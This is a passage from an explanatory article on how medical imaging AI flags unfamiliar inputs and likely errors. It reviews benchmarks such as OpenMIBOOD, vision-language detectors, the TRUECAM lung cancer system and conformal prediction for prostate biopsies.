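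*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, and that withholding uncertain predictions can widen accuracy gaps between groups. If the detector falsely flagged people with dark skin more often, they would get fewer automatic answers and might wait longer for a diagnosis.

Diagnostic accuracy may depend more on the mix of diseases than on skin tone. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model on patients from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model's errors were associated with certain categories of disease, but the study found no association with patients' age, sex or skin type. Only 63 patients had one of the two darkest skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, so the study could have missed a real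 difference.

When a model does worse on dark skin, the cause could be the skin tone itself or diseases that are rarer in the model's training data. These explanations are hard to separate because the mix of diseases can differ between skin types, as it does in Fitzpatrick 17k, a public collection covering 114 conditions, according to *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025). *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) examines this question using a collection of biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. It reports a gap between skin tones of a few AUROC points in pooled analyses, but notes that several studies found lower accuracy on darker skin.

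### Teaching the model the missing conditions

Once a clinic has collected enough cases of a condition, the model can learn to diagnose it instead of flagging it. Rikhye and colleagues tried several ways to adapt their model to the Bay Area patients, whose mix of conditions differed from that in the training data. They measured top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the model's first three.

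| Change to the model | Photographs by clinicians | Photographs by patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Scores adjusted to the new mix of conditions | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrained with a random sample of the new cases | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrained with mostly less common conditions | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Only the final layer retrained on those conditions, scores adjusted | 85.9% | 84.2% |

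*Top-3 accuracy from Rikhye and colleagues.*

Both retraining samples came from a fifth of the new cases, but the one that favoured conditions uncommon in the original training data helped much more. Retraining only the final layer worked at least as well as retraining the whole network, which suggests that the network already had useful features for these conditions and mainly needed examples linking those features to the conditions' names. Dermatologists scored 77.8% and 86.8% on the same patients, so the adapted model overtook them on photographs taken by clinicians but not on those taken by patients.

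*SkinGPT-X* (2026) presents a system of cooperating AI agents designed to name rare diseases directly. The system was more accurate than several other medical models on 564 images of eight rare conditions, including a dangerous skin cancer called cutaneous neuroendocrine carcinoma. One of those models was PanDerm, a large dermatology network. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports that PanDerm had outperformed other pretrained networks on nine of ten public datasets.

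However, three of the eight groups in the rare-disease test have 81 to 115 images each. Some of the 199 rare conditions in Google's study had a single case, which is too few to teach a model the condition or to measure whether it has learned it. Patients with those conditions still depend on a detector that flags their condition as unfamiliar.

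## Comparing detectors across medical imaging benchmarks

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because each study uses its own classifier and unfamiliar images. A benchmark avoids this by running many detectors on the same classifiers and test images. OpenMIBOOD, which Gutbrod and colleagues published in 2025, does this for 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. All 24 are post-hoc, meaning a hospital can add them to a finished classifier without retraining it.

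### Three classifiers and three grades of shift

The first classifier examines small crops from microscope slides of tumours and decides whether each shows a dividing cell, a lookalike or neither. The other two are the surgical instrument classifier and the brain-scan classifier for Alzheimer's disease. Gutbrod and colleagues sorted the unfamiliar images for each one into three grades:

| | Tumour slides (MIDOG) | Gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) | Brain MRI (OASIS-3) |
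|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Other slide scanners | Smoke in the picture | A withheld scanner, a different type of MRI image |
| Near-OOD | Other human and canine tumours, mostly with a different scanner or stain | Other instruments, some in other operations | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans |
| Far-OOD | Cervical cells, breast cells drawn through a needle | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

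The detectors belong to three families. Output-based detectors use the classifier's probabilities or diagnostic scores, feature-based detectors use its embeddings, and hybrids use both. ViM, the most successful hybrid, combines the energy score with a measure of how much of the embedding lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

| Detector | Family | Tumour slides | Surgery | Brain MRI |
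|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, weighted layers | Features | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 |
| ViM | Hybrid | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | Features | 0.632 | 0.765 | 0.962 |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Features | 0.522 | 0.677 | 0.717 |
| Softmax confidence | Outputs | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 |
| Energy score | Outputs | 0.569 | 0.402 | 0.494 |

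*AUROC on near-OOD images, from Gutbrod and colleagues.*

Feature-based detectors had the highest average AUROC in all three domains, with 0.661 on tumour slides, 0.707 on surgery and 0.921 on brain scans. Output-based detectors averaged 0.558, 0.495 and 0.521 respectively, and hybrids fell in between. Much of the lead on tumour slides comes from the weighted-layer Mahalanobis detector, without which the feature-based average there drops to 0.609.

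The relative Mahalanobis distance did worse than the plain one in every domain. The gap was 0.245 for the two-class brain-scan classifier, 0.110 for the three-class tumour classifier, and 0.088 for the seven-class instrument classifier. Three classifiers are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are consistent with the suspicion that the subtraction discards more information when there are few classes, as it may have done in the Holter test.

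The brain scans showing strokes or tumours came from other collections, with their own equipment and processing, so the detectors' high scores on them do not prove that they recognised the disease. The plain Mahalanobis distance detected the covariate-shifted scans just as well, with an AUROC of 0.963, even though these showed no new disease.

### A new scanner is easier to detect than a new tumour

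Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the leading detector's results may be misleading. The detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance at many layers and learns how to weight these distances from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. These examples came from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images, which gave the detector an advantage it would not have with a new kind of input.

The tumour slides can also be used to separate the effect of a new disease from that of new equipment, because two of the near-OOD groups, domains 5 and 7, came from the same institute as the training slides, with the same scanner and staining protocol.

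| Slides | Difference from training | Mahalanobis, weighted layers | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains 1b and 1c | Scanner | 0.992 | 0.586 | 0.534 |
| Domain 2 | Tumour, plus scanner or stain | 0.996 | 0.689 | 0.567 |
| Domain 5 | Tumour | 0.715 | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Domain 7 | Tumour | 0.738 | 0.525 | 0.537 |

*AUROC from Gutbrod and colleagues.*

The leading detector recognised a new scanner almost perfectly but was mediocre when only the tumour was new. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to its use of early layers, which respond to edges and colours. At a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar crops, it would wrongly flag about 1% of familiar crops in the test against domain 2, but 84% in the test against domain 5 and 87% against domain 7. (The paper defines its FPR95 the other way round, but the figures for tumour slides are all whole multiples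 of 1/251, and there were 251 familiar test crops.)

### Surgical images that reversed the grading

In the surgery benchmark, far-OOD images were often harder to detect than near-OOD ones, although they should be the easiest. AUROC fell from 0.811 on near-OOD images to 0.553 on far-OOD ones for ViM, and from 0.765 to 0.515 for the last-layer Mahalanobis distance. One far-OOD dataset consists of 1,000 pictures of bowel polyps, and the classifier labelled many of them "No-Instrument" with more confidence than it had on familiar images. That label is nearly always correct, because only ten of the pictures contain an instrument.

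On smoky images, softmax confidence scored 0.320 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.341, whereas a detector should score about 0.5 if the classifier simply ignores smoke. The way the team divided the videos may explain the low scores. The clean test images came from one operation that was absent from training, while the smoky ones came from five operations, four of which had supplied clean images for training. A smoky image from one of those four could easily resemble the training images more closely than a clean image from the unseen operation.

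### Rankings from everyday photographs

On the everyday photographs in ImageNet, output-based detectors tended to do better than feature-based ones, the reverse of the medical result, so choosing a detector by its ImageNet results would have been a mistake here. ViM came closest to working well on both, with an average AUROC of 0.807 on the near-OOD medical images and 0.721 on ImageNet. In *BootOOD* (2025), which used a smaller version of ImageNet, the weighted-layer Mahalanobis detector reached only 0.543 on near-OOD photographs, compared with 0.787 for ViM.

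Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less than photographs and that medical classifiers have fewer classes, so their embeddings cluster more tightly. Another possible explanation is that photograph benchmarks mostly test detectors on new kinds of object, whereas most of the medical near-OOD images also involve new equipment. In domains 5 and 7, where only the tumour was new, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance had almost no advantage over softmax confidence.

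An earlier comparison, *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020), also found that rankings from everyday photographs did not carry over. It tested detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and slides of lymph nodes. Its ranking was almost the opposite of one from a 2018 study of everyday photographs, although it used the same code for the methods they shared.

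### Chest diseases that every detector missed

Cao and colleagues divided unfamiliar inputs into three categories by the reason for rejecting them. Some were unrelated to the task, such as a wrist X-ray sent to a chest model. Others were incorrectly prepared, such as a side view sent to a model for front views. The rest were correctly taken images that the training data did not represent, such as those of an unseen disease.

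Many methods handled the first two categories adequately, except on the lymph node slides. To test detection of unseen diseases, the team withheld chest X-rays with an enlarged heart, a nodule, a mass or a pneumothorax. They tuned each detector on one of these conditions and tested it on the other three, using equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. No method was significantly more accurate than guessing across all the repeated trials. The familiar and unfamiliar X-rays came from the same collection, so the detectors could not rely on differences between hospitals.

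The best method on average was a simple classifier trained on embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images, with the Mahalanobis distance close behind. Cao and colleagues recommend the classifier as a default. But it needs examples of unfamiliar images for training, and it failed on new diseases despite having the best average.

Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2024 survey. Mahalanobis detectors generally did very well on contextual shifts, such as the wrong body part, and poorly on unseen diseases, including those in retinal scans and skin images. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found unseen heart diseases hard to detect in their ECG experiments.

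This may be partly because the distance adds up many small differences. Suppose an embedding has 100 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. The squared distance of a familiar image is then 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. A new scanner that shifts every number by 0.5 raises that average by 100 × 0.25 = 25. A new disease that shifts two numbers by 2 raises it by only 8, although each shift is four times as large.

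In this invented example, the AUROC would be about 0.87 for the scanner and 0.65 for the disease. A detector that used only the two affected numbers would reach about 0.93, but nobody knows in advance which numbers an unseen disease will change.

Overlap between the known diseases makes the problem worse. Hong and colleagues cite a study in which the Mahalanobis distance did much worse on chest X-rays than on photographs, apparently because the X-ray classes were less separated in the embedding. If pneumonia and fluid around the lungs already overlap there, images of a third disease can easily fall among them. The classifier may also have discarded the relevant features by its last hidden layer, as with the pacemakers.

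### Matching an image to written class names

A vision-language model can use written descriptions of the familiar classes to determine whether an image belongs to any of them. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained with a contrastive loss to match images with text, much as the Mayo Clinic model was trained to match ECGs with health records. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of sentences such as "A fundus image showing diabetic retinopathy" and picks the closest. This requires no labelled training images for the task, but Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025) caution in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* that accuracy often falls considerably on outside data.

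Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested several ways of turning these comparisons into an OOD score. Their main one, maximum concept matching (MCM), applies softmax to the cosine similarities s(1) to s(M) between the image and the M descriptions:

OOD score = −maxⱼ { exp(s(j)/τ) / [exp(s(1)/τ) + … + exp(s(M)/τ)] }

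Suppose a model compares each image with two descriptions, one of a healthy retina and one of diabetic retinopathy, at a temperature τ of 0.05. A retinal photograph with similarities of 0.20 and 0.30 gets a top probability of 88%. A picture of a dog with similarities of 0.00 and 0.10 also gets 88%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two similarities, as in an ordinary softmax classifier.

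The highest similarity would separate these two images, since it is 0.30 for one and 0.10 for the other. On a model for tissue slides, it detected everyday photographs much better than MCM, with an AUROC of 0.832 against 0.519. But it was worse than chance at detecting unseen diseases on the other two models.

Ju and colleagues tried to improve MCM with hierarchical prompts, which add details such as anatomy and lesion shape to the class names.

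| Model and prompts | Unseen disease | Covariate shift | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR (retina), class names | 0.539 | 0.424 | 0.764 |
| FLAIR, hierarchical | 0.667 | 0.877 | 0.824 |
| UniMedCLIP (chest), class names | 0.537 | 0.759 | 0.629 |
| UniMedCLIP, hierarchical | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.351 |
| QuiltNet (lung tissue), class names | 0.559 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| QuiltNet, hierarchical | 0.630 | 0.375 | 0.593 |

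*AUROC for MCM, from Ju and colleagues.*

With class names alone, MCM was barely better than chance at detecting unseen diseases. The longer descriptions improved this, but a simpler version of them lowered UniMedCLIP's AUROC on everyday photographs to 0.133. Ju and colleagues found that some medical models assign all such photographs to a single class with high confidence. Meta CLIP, a general-purpose model, detected the photographs with an AUROC of 0.99 but could not classify the medical images.

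For QuiltNet, the covariate shift was from lung to colon tissue with the same diagnoses. MCM may have failed to detect it because a description of a benign tumour or an adenocarcinoma can fit both organs. Fine-tuning on a few labelled images, combined with hierarchical prompts, raised the AUROC for unseen diseases to between 0.695 and 0.779, but the model then needs training for each task.

Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*, point out that two images can have the same highest similarity but match the other descriptions quite differently. Their newer detector therefore keeps every similarity from several layers instead of reducing them to one number. It adds a compressed image embedding and measures the Mahalanobis distance of the combined list from the lists for familiar images.

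With UniMedCLIP, CLASP reached an AUROC of 0.875 on the near-OOD tumour slides, compared with 0.546 for Rai and colleagues' layer selection. This is arguably more impressive than the weighted-layer Mahalanobis detector's 0.918, because CLASP needs no unfamiliar examples. But the 0.875 covers all seven domains, five of which also differ in scanner or stain. With BioMedCLIP, a Mahalanobis detector that used only image embeddings outperformed CLASP, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge that semantic shifts remain difficult.

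### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some of a classifier's errors, because classifiers also misclassify familiar images. The table, which uses invented counts, divides 1,000 images by whether they are familiar and whether the classifier is right.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 810, such as a typical mole labelled benign | 90, such as a melanoma that looks like a mole |
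| Unfamiliar input | 40, such as a bowel polyp labelled "No-Instrument" | 60, such as a rare skin disease labelled acne |

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and gets 150 wrong, including 60 of the unfamiliar ones. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags the 100 unfamiliar images for review. This catches 60 errors but also sends 40 correct answers for review and leaves 90 errors among the 900 answers that nobody reviews. A perfect failure detector flags exactly the 150 wrong answers.

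### Plain confidence is hard to beat at finding errors

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested whether newer scores find a classifier's errors better than softmax confidence does. They compared nine scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. The scores included Monte Carlo dropout, network ensembles, and ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. They used AUROC to measure how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones.

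None of the newer scores consistently beat softmax confidence. The result was the same with two other network designs, though only the scores that did not require separate training were retested. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but were not consistently better at identifying the errors that remained. Softmax confidence still missed many errors on most datasets when the false alarm rate was 20%.

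Softmax confidence is better than distance from the training data at flagging familiar images that resemble two diseases. Such an image may lie between two known classes, close to many training images, so its distance is small. But softmax splits the probability between the two diseases, which lowers the top probability.

TrustScore, one of the tested scores, compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. It did badly on kidney cells and pneumonia X-rays, where the classes were less separated in the embedding. The Mahalanobis distance has a similar weakness on unseen chest diseases.

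Better calibration does not necessarily improve error detection either. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that gave the same answers. One reported its true probability p of being right, while the other reported 0.9 + 0.1p, so its confidence was always at least 90%. The calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both models had an AUROC of 0.82 for finding errors because they ranked the cases in the same order. A hospital could flag the same cases with either model by setting a different threshold for the overconfident one.

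The study focused on familiar images, so it left open whether newer scores help when the data change. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, added dataset shifts to four tasks. They removed images one by one, starting with those with the lowest confidence scores, and averaged the error rate on the remaining images across all steps. This average, called AURC, is lower when the classifier is more accurate or the score is better at finding its errors.

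| Score | Chest X-rays, no shift | Chest X-rays, other collection | Skin, no shift | Skin, unseen lesion subtypes | Cell microscopy, other batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 15.3 | 23.1 | 0.5 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.9 | 22.1 | 0.5 | 49.3 | 31.8 |
| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 51.1 | 61.9 |
| Learned confidence (DeVries and Taylor) | 14.7 | 23.5 | 0.8 | 45.5 | 51.4 |

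*AURC in percent, from Bungert and colleagues. Lower is better.*

No alternative to softmax confidence was better across all the shifts, though averaging softmax outputs over Monte Carlo dropout runs usually improved on it slightly. The learned confidence score, proposed for OOD detection, was the best on skin images from one hospital but did poorly on those from another. On unseen lesion subtypes, every method left an average error rate of at least 45%. Bungert and colleagues conclude that such systems are not reliable enough for high-stakes medical use.

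Bernhardt and colleagues had avoided AURC because a more accurate classifier can make its confidence score look better than it is. AUROC, which they used instead, is therefore fairer for comparing confidence scores, but AURC is closer to what a hospital needs to know about the whole system. Neither study tested the Mahalanobis distance, but Anthony and Kamnitsas later found it generally worse than softmax confidence at finding classification errors on images with artefacts.

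Later work supports using simple confidence scores. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports that large comparisons on image classifiers keep finding these scores hard to beat once the classifiers are well trained. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) studies classifiers that withhold their least confident answers. Rescaling the confidence to improve calibration did not make them better at choosing which answers to withhold. The classifiers became confidently wrong more often as dataset shift increased, so the paper recommends adding a safeguard that detects the shift.

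## Cancer slides sent back to the pathologist

In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a system called TRUECAM to classify tumours on tissue slides as adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer. The classification influences treatment. TRUECAM combines the two safeguards by withholding uncertain answers and checking separately for unfamiliar slides.

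A scanned slide is too large for a neural network to process at once, so software cuts it into hundreds or thousands of tiles. In the main version of TRUECAM, an image classifier called Inception-v3 assigns each tile a probability for each subtype, and these probabilities are averaged over all tiles to give the result for the slide. Pathologists did not label individual tiles, so during training every tile from an adenocarcinoma slide counts as adenocarcinoma, even if it shows only normal lung.

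### Keeping unlike tiles apart

Training can give very different inputs nearly the same embedding, a problem known as feature collapse. No distance-based detector can then tell them apart. TRUECAM's first part, a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), is meant to prevent this by keeping distances between embeddings h(x) roughly in line with distances between the tiles themselves:

L₁ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

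If L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 2, two tiles that are 10 units apart must have embeddings between 5 and 20 units apart.

To enforce this, SNGP limits how much each layer can stretch its input. The greatest possible stretch is the spectral norm λ of the layer's weight matrix W. If λ exceeds a limit c, SNGP replaces W with cW/λ during training.

This rule guarantees only the upper bound. A layer whose weights are all zero satisfies the rule but gives every input the same output, a collapse that Deep SVDD also has to avoid. In networks whose layers add a correction to their input, limiting the correction also prevents collapse, but Inception-v3's layers do not work this way. Only experiments can therefore show whether TRUECAM preserves distances.

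The network's final layer is replaced by an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty depends on how close an input is to the training data. It treats two embeddings as similar if they are close together:

k(h₁, h₂) = exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2)

With a single training tile and no noise, the variance at a new tile is 1 − k². It is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and almost at its maximum of 1 at a distance of 3. SNGP needs only one run, which made it five times faster than Monte Carlo dropout in this study.

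SNGP also raised the share of patients assigned the correct cancer subtype from 84.3% to 87.5% on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), an American research collection.

### Discarding tiles that could belong to either cancer

The second part of TRUECAM removes tiles that don't help separate the subtypes. Zhang and colleagues sorted the training tiles into three clusters by their embeddings. Adenocarcinoma tiles dominated one cluster, squamous tiles dominated another, and the third was mixed. The researchers measured how mixed the clusters were using entropy, which is highest when the two subtypes are evenly split.

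The mixed cluster contained two-thirds of all training tiles. The team discarded those tiles and trained a new network on the rest. The system also excludes any tiles in a new slide that fall into this cluster.

Removing these tiles improved patient-level accuracy by 2.8% on TCGA and 8.1% on slides from a second American programme, the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC). Removing the same number at random reduced accuracy, so the gain came from the choice of tiles. A pathologist who examined two slides without seeing the model's output found inflamed normal lung, connective tissue or dead tissue in the ambiguous regions. Two slides is a small sample, but the finding is plausible because such tissue occurs alongside both cancers.

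### A cut-off from 99 earlier cases

The third part, conformal prediction, turns probabilities into a set of possible diagnoses. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, including one that looks for heart attacks on ECGs. Developers need a calibration set, a group of cases with known diagnoses that the classifier did not see in training. Each calibration case gets a score:

s = 1 − the probability the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis

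A high score means that the classifier gave the correct diagnosis a low probability. For R calibration cases and an error limit α, the cut-off is the ⌈(R + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and an error limit of 10%, 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.60:

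| | Probability of adenocarcinoma | Probability of squamous carcinoma | Scores | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08, 0.92 | Adenocarcinoma |
| Patient B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | Both |

Patient A gets a diagnosis. Patient B's set contains both subtypes, so the case goes to a pathologist.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new patient resembles the 99 calibration patients, the score for the new patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor classifier produces more sets with both subtypes.

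Zhang and colleagues calibrated with 100 patients. At an error limit of 5%, the cut-off is the 96th smallest score. At 1%, it is the largest score, so one unusual calibration patient determines how many future patients the system defers.

The limit also applies across all patients, including those whose set contains both subtypes, which always counts as correct. The error rate can therefore be higher among patients who receive a single answer. At the 1% limit, SNGP without tile removal was wrong for 1.9% of these patients on TCGA.

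### Why unfamiliar slides have to go first

The counting argument fails if the new patient does not resemble the calibration patients. A slide of normal lung tissue is an extreme case because neither subtype is correct, so no set can contain the correct diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 218 slides of normal tissue taken from near lung tumours. When they mixed equal numbers of normal and cancer cases, the sets contained the correct diagnosis in only 47.7% of cases, although the target was 95%. This is close to the 47.5% expected if the sets are correct for 95% of the cancer cases and none of the normal ones.

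TRUECAM therefore screens slides before making a diagnosis. The team compared two OOD scores. One uses the uncertainty from the Gaussian process, and the other is 1 minus the average top probability of the tiles.

| Network | AUROC, uncertainty | AUROC, probability |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.910 | 0.960 |
| UNI | 0.983 | 0.967 |
| CONCH | 0.993 | 0.854 |

*Detection of normal lung slides, from Zhang and colleagues.*

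With Inception-v3, SNGP's uncertainty estimates were less useful than ordinary probabilities. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, preprint, January 2025) suggests that distance from the training data is more informative with UNI and CONCH, which are foundation models for pathology, because their embeddings are richer.

The Inception-v3 version caught 98% of the normal slides but also rejected 13.1% of the cancer cases. This raised the share of correct sets in the equal mixture to 93.1%. The preprint instead tested on 698 slides of cancers from outside the lung, where catching 99% of them meant rejecting 39% of the familiar cases.

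Some unfamiliar slides still get through, so TRUECAM adjusts the cut-off to compensate, a step called conformal risk control. The adjustment cannot make a normal slide's diagnosis correct, so it has to produce more sets with both subtypes for the cancer patients until the overall share of correct sets reaches 95%. This worked across a range of mixtures in the experiments, but the calibration data must include unfamiliar slides, so a hospital would have to know roughly what kind to expect and how many.

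Normal tissue is also a narrow test of whether the detector can flag unfamiliar slides. The original training slides contained plenty of it, and the network was trained on less of it only after the ambiguous tiles were removed. If the normal slides were also prepared differently from the cancer slides (TCGA holds both frozen and paraffin-embedded tissue), the detector could have responded to the preparation instead of the tissue. Zhang and colleagues did not test slides of other lung cancers, such as small-cell carcinoma, for which both of the network's possible answers would be wrong and potentially harmful.

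### How many patients get an answer

The full system made far fewer errors than the original network, partly because it diagnosed fewer patients.

| Version | Wrong subtype | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original Inception-v3 | 14 | 0 |
| With SNGP | 11 | 0 |
| With SNGP and tile removal | 9 | 0 |
| Full TRUECAM, 5% error limit | Fewer than 4 | 15 |

*Approximate numbers among 89 TCGA test patients, based on the results of Zhang and colleagues.*

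About half of the improvement came from better diagnoses and the other half from deferring 17% of the patients. This trade-off seems reasonable at the 5% limit.

A 1% error limit sends many more slides back to the pathologist. The published comparisons imply that SNGP with conformal prediction, but without tile removal, gave a single correct answer for roughly 37 of the 89 TCGA patients and only about 66 of the 316 CPTAC patients. Tile removal increased the CPTAC number, but a hospital that wanted a 1% error rate from this network should still expect its pathologists to read a large share of the slides.

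These figures exclude the familiar slides that the OOD check rejects. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have slides that show only normal tissue. At the published rates, the check would flag about 20 of these and 128 of the 980 cancer patients, so only one flag in seven would be correct. If conformal prediction then deferred 17% of the rest, pathologists would receive almost 300 cases in total. The real number could be lower, since both steps flag low probabilities and may often select the same patients.

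A better underlying network reduces the need for deferral. Without TRUECAM, UNI was right for 93.1% of TCGA patients and CONCH for 92.1%. SNGP and tile removal reduced their errors by only 10% and 8%. Another foundation model, TITAN, was wrong in fewer than 5% of cases. With the error limit set at 5%, the cut-off became so strict that some patients' sets contained no diagnosis, because the rule permits up to 5% errors and TITAN made fewer.

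Zhang and colleagues also used 3,123 slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong and 14,932 slides from five collections covering other cancers. TRUECAM improved the foundation models in 15 of 16 comparisons at Queen Mary and 65 of 80 on the other cancers. However, the team trained new classifiers on Queen Mary slides before testing there, so the result shows that the method can be rebuilt at another hospital but does not show that a finished model can be moved there safely.

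CPTAC is the better test of such a move, because the Inception-v3 networks had been trained only on TCGA. Even there, conformal prediction met its targets after the team recalibrated it with 100 CPTAC patients. A hospital adopting the system would need a similar number of its own diagnosed cases.

### Differences by sex and race

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the patient groups with the best and worst results, both in accuracy and in the average number of diagnoses in a set. With two possible subtypes, a larger average for a group usually means that the system defers more of its patients.

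| Gap | Reduction on TCGA | Reduction on CPTAC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 38.1% | 78.3% |
| Diagnoses per set, by race | 42.2% | 27.4% |
| Diagnoses per set, by sex | 51.6% | 73.0% |

*Inception-v3 with SNGP and tile removal, compared with the original network. The set sizes are for a 10% error limit. From Zhang and colleagues.*

The gaps in accuracy between men and women also shrank where they had been large, which is encouraging because the training did not explicitly aim at fairness. But the racial groups in TCGA were "White", "Others" and "Not reported", and gaps involving the last group, which had 165 of the 941 patients, are hard to interpret because those patients' race is unknown.

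The "Others" group had only 98 patients, or about 20 in a typical test split. In a group of 20, accuracy can easily vary by 8 percentage points by chance, and this variation shrinks as a model makes fewer errors. Some of the apparent gain in fairness may therefore reflect the gain in accuracy.

### Stored slides and working hospitals

All the TRUECAM results come from stored slides with known diagnoses. No pathologist received a deferred case, so the study did not measure how long reviews would take, how often pathologists would overrule the system, or whether patients would benefit. Zhang and colleagues say prospective studies are needed before routine use.

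The universities' announcements are more enthusiastic. Vanderbilt Health says error rates reliably met preset targets, but doesn't mention that this depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026) does attribute the results to computational experiments and presents TRUECAM as a foundation for safe clinical use, which fairly describes the evidence.

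### Prostate biopsies that were hard to call

Conformal prediction can also flag unusual tissue without a separate OOD check, though it may flag nearly everything. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a system that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies and was trained on data from a screening study in Stockholm.

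The team calibrated benign biopsies and cancers separately, because a single error limit can allow many missed cancers when cancer is uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 biopsies contain cancer, an overall error limit of 1% permits ten errors. All ten could be missed cancers, a fifth of the cancers present, and a separate limit for cancers prevents this.

On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data, the original system made 14 errors. With conformal prediction at a confidence level of 99.9%, it made one and flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for a pathologist.

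The calibration set was too small, however, to guarantee the 99.9%. By the quantile rule, an error limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration cases for each class. Olsson and colleagues had 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers, enough to support about 99.8% and 99.7% respectively. The calibration biopsies also came from only 123 men, and samples from the same man are likely to resemble each other.

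The harder test used 179 biopsies with rare cancers or benign tissue that resembles cancer. The system had seen few or no examples of these in training.

| | Biopsies | Errors without conformal prediction | Errors with it | Flagged | Single correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign lookalikes | 108 | 34 | 2 | 106 | 0 |
| Rare cancers | 71 | 10 | 1 | 37 | 33 |
| Total | 179 | 44 | 3 | 143 | 33 |

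*Calculated from the results of Olsson and colleagues for each type of tissue.*

Errors fell from 25% to 2%, but the system flagged 80% of the biopsies and gave no correct answers on the benign lookalikes. The original system had been right about roughly 100 of the 143 flagged biopsies, so most of the flags were unnecessary in hindsight. Sending this many to an expert is still sensible for tissue that pathologists themselves find difficult, but it would make the system pointless for ordinary biopsies.

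For every biopsy it flagged in this test, the system returned a set containing both diagnoses. It never returned an empty set, which would have indicated tissue unlike either class. The system flagged the rare tissue because it seemed to lie between benign and malignant, and it would not have flagged unfamiliar tissue that strongly resembled one of the two. It did not flag two of the six biopsies with Cowper's glands, small normal glands near the prostate, and wrongly diagnosed them as cancer.

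The guarantee also failed on slides from a new scanner and from two other hospitals, where errors exceeded the chosen limits. A statistical test comparing the new predictions with the calibration ones detected the change of scanner with only 49 biopsies, and the two changes of hospital with 10 and 12. The test takes little effort for a hospital about to install such a system, but it detects a problem with a whole batch, not with an individual patient. Olsson and colleagues did not validate their system prospectively either.

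A set of several diagnoses can still give a pathologist more information than a warning alone. When the system graded how aggressive a cancer was, its larger sets typically contained two of the five grades. At a confidence level of 80%, the sets included 83% of the grades that 23 specialists gave to the same biopsies.

### Comparing a slide with one example and a description

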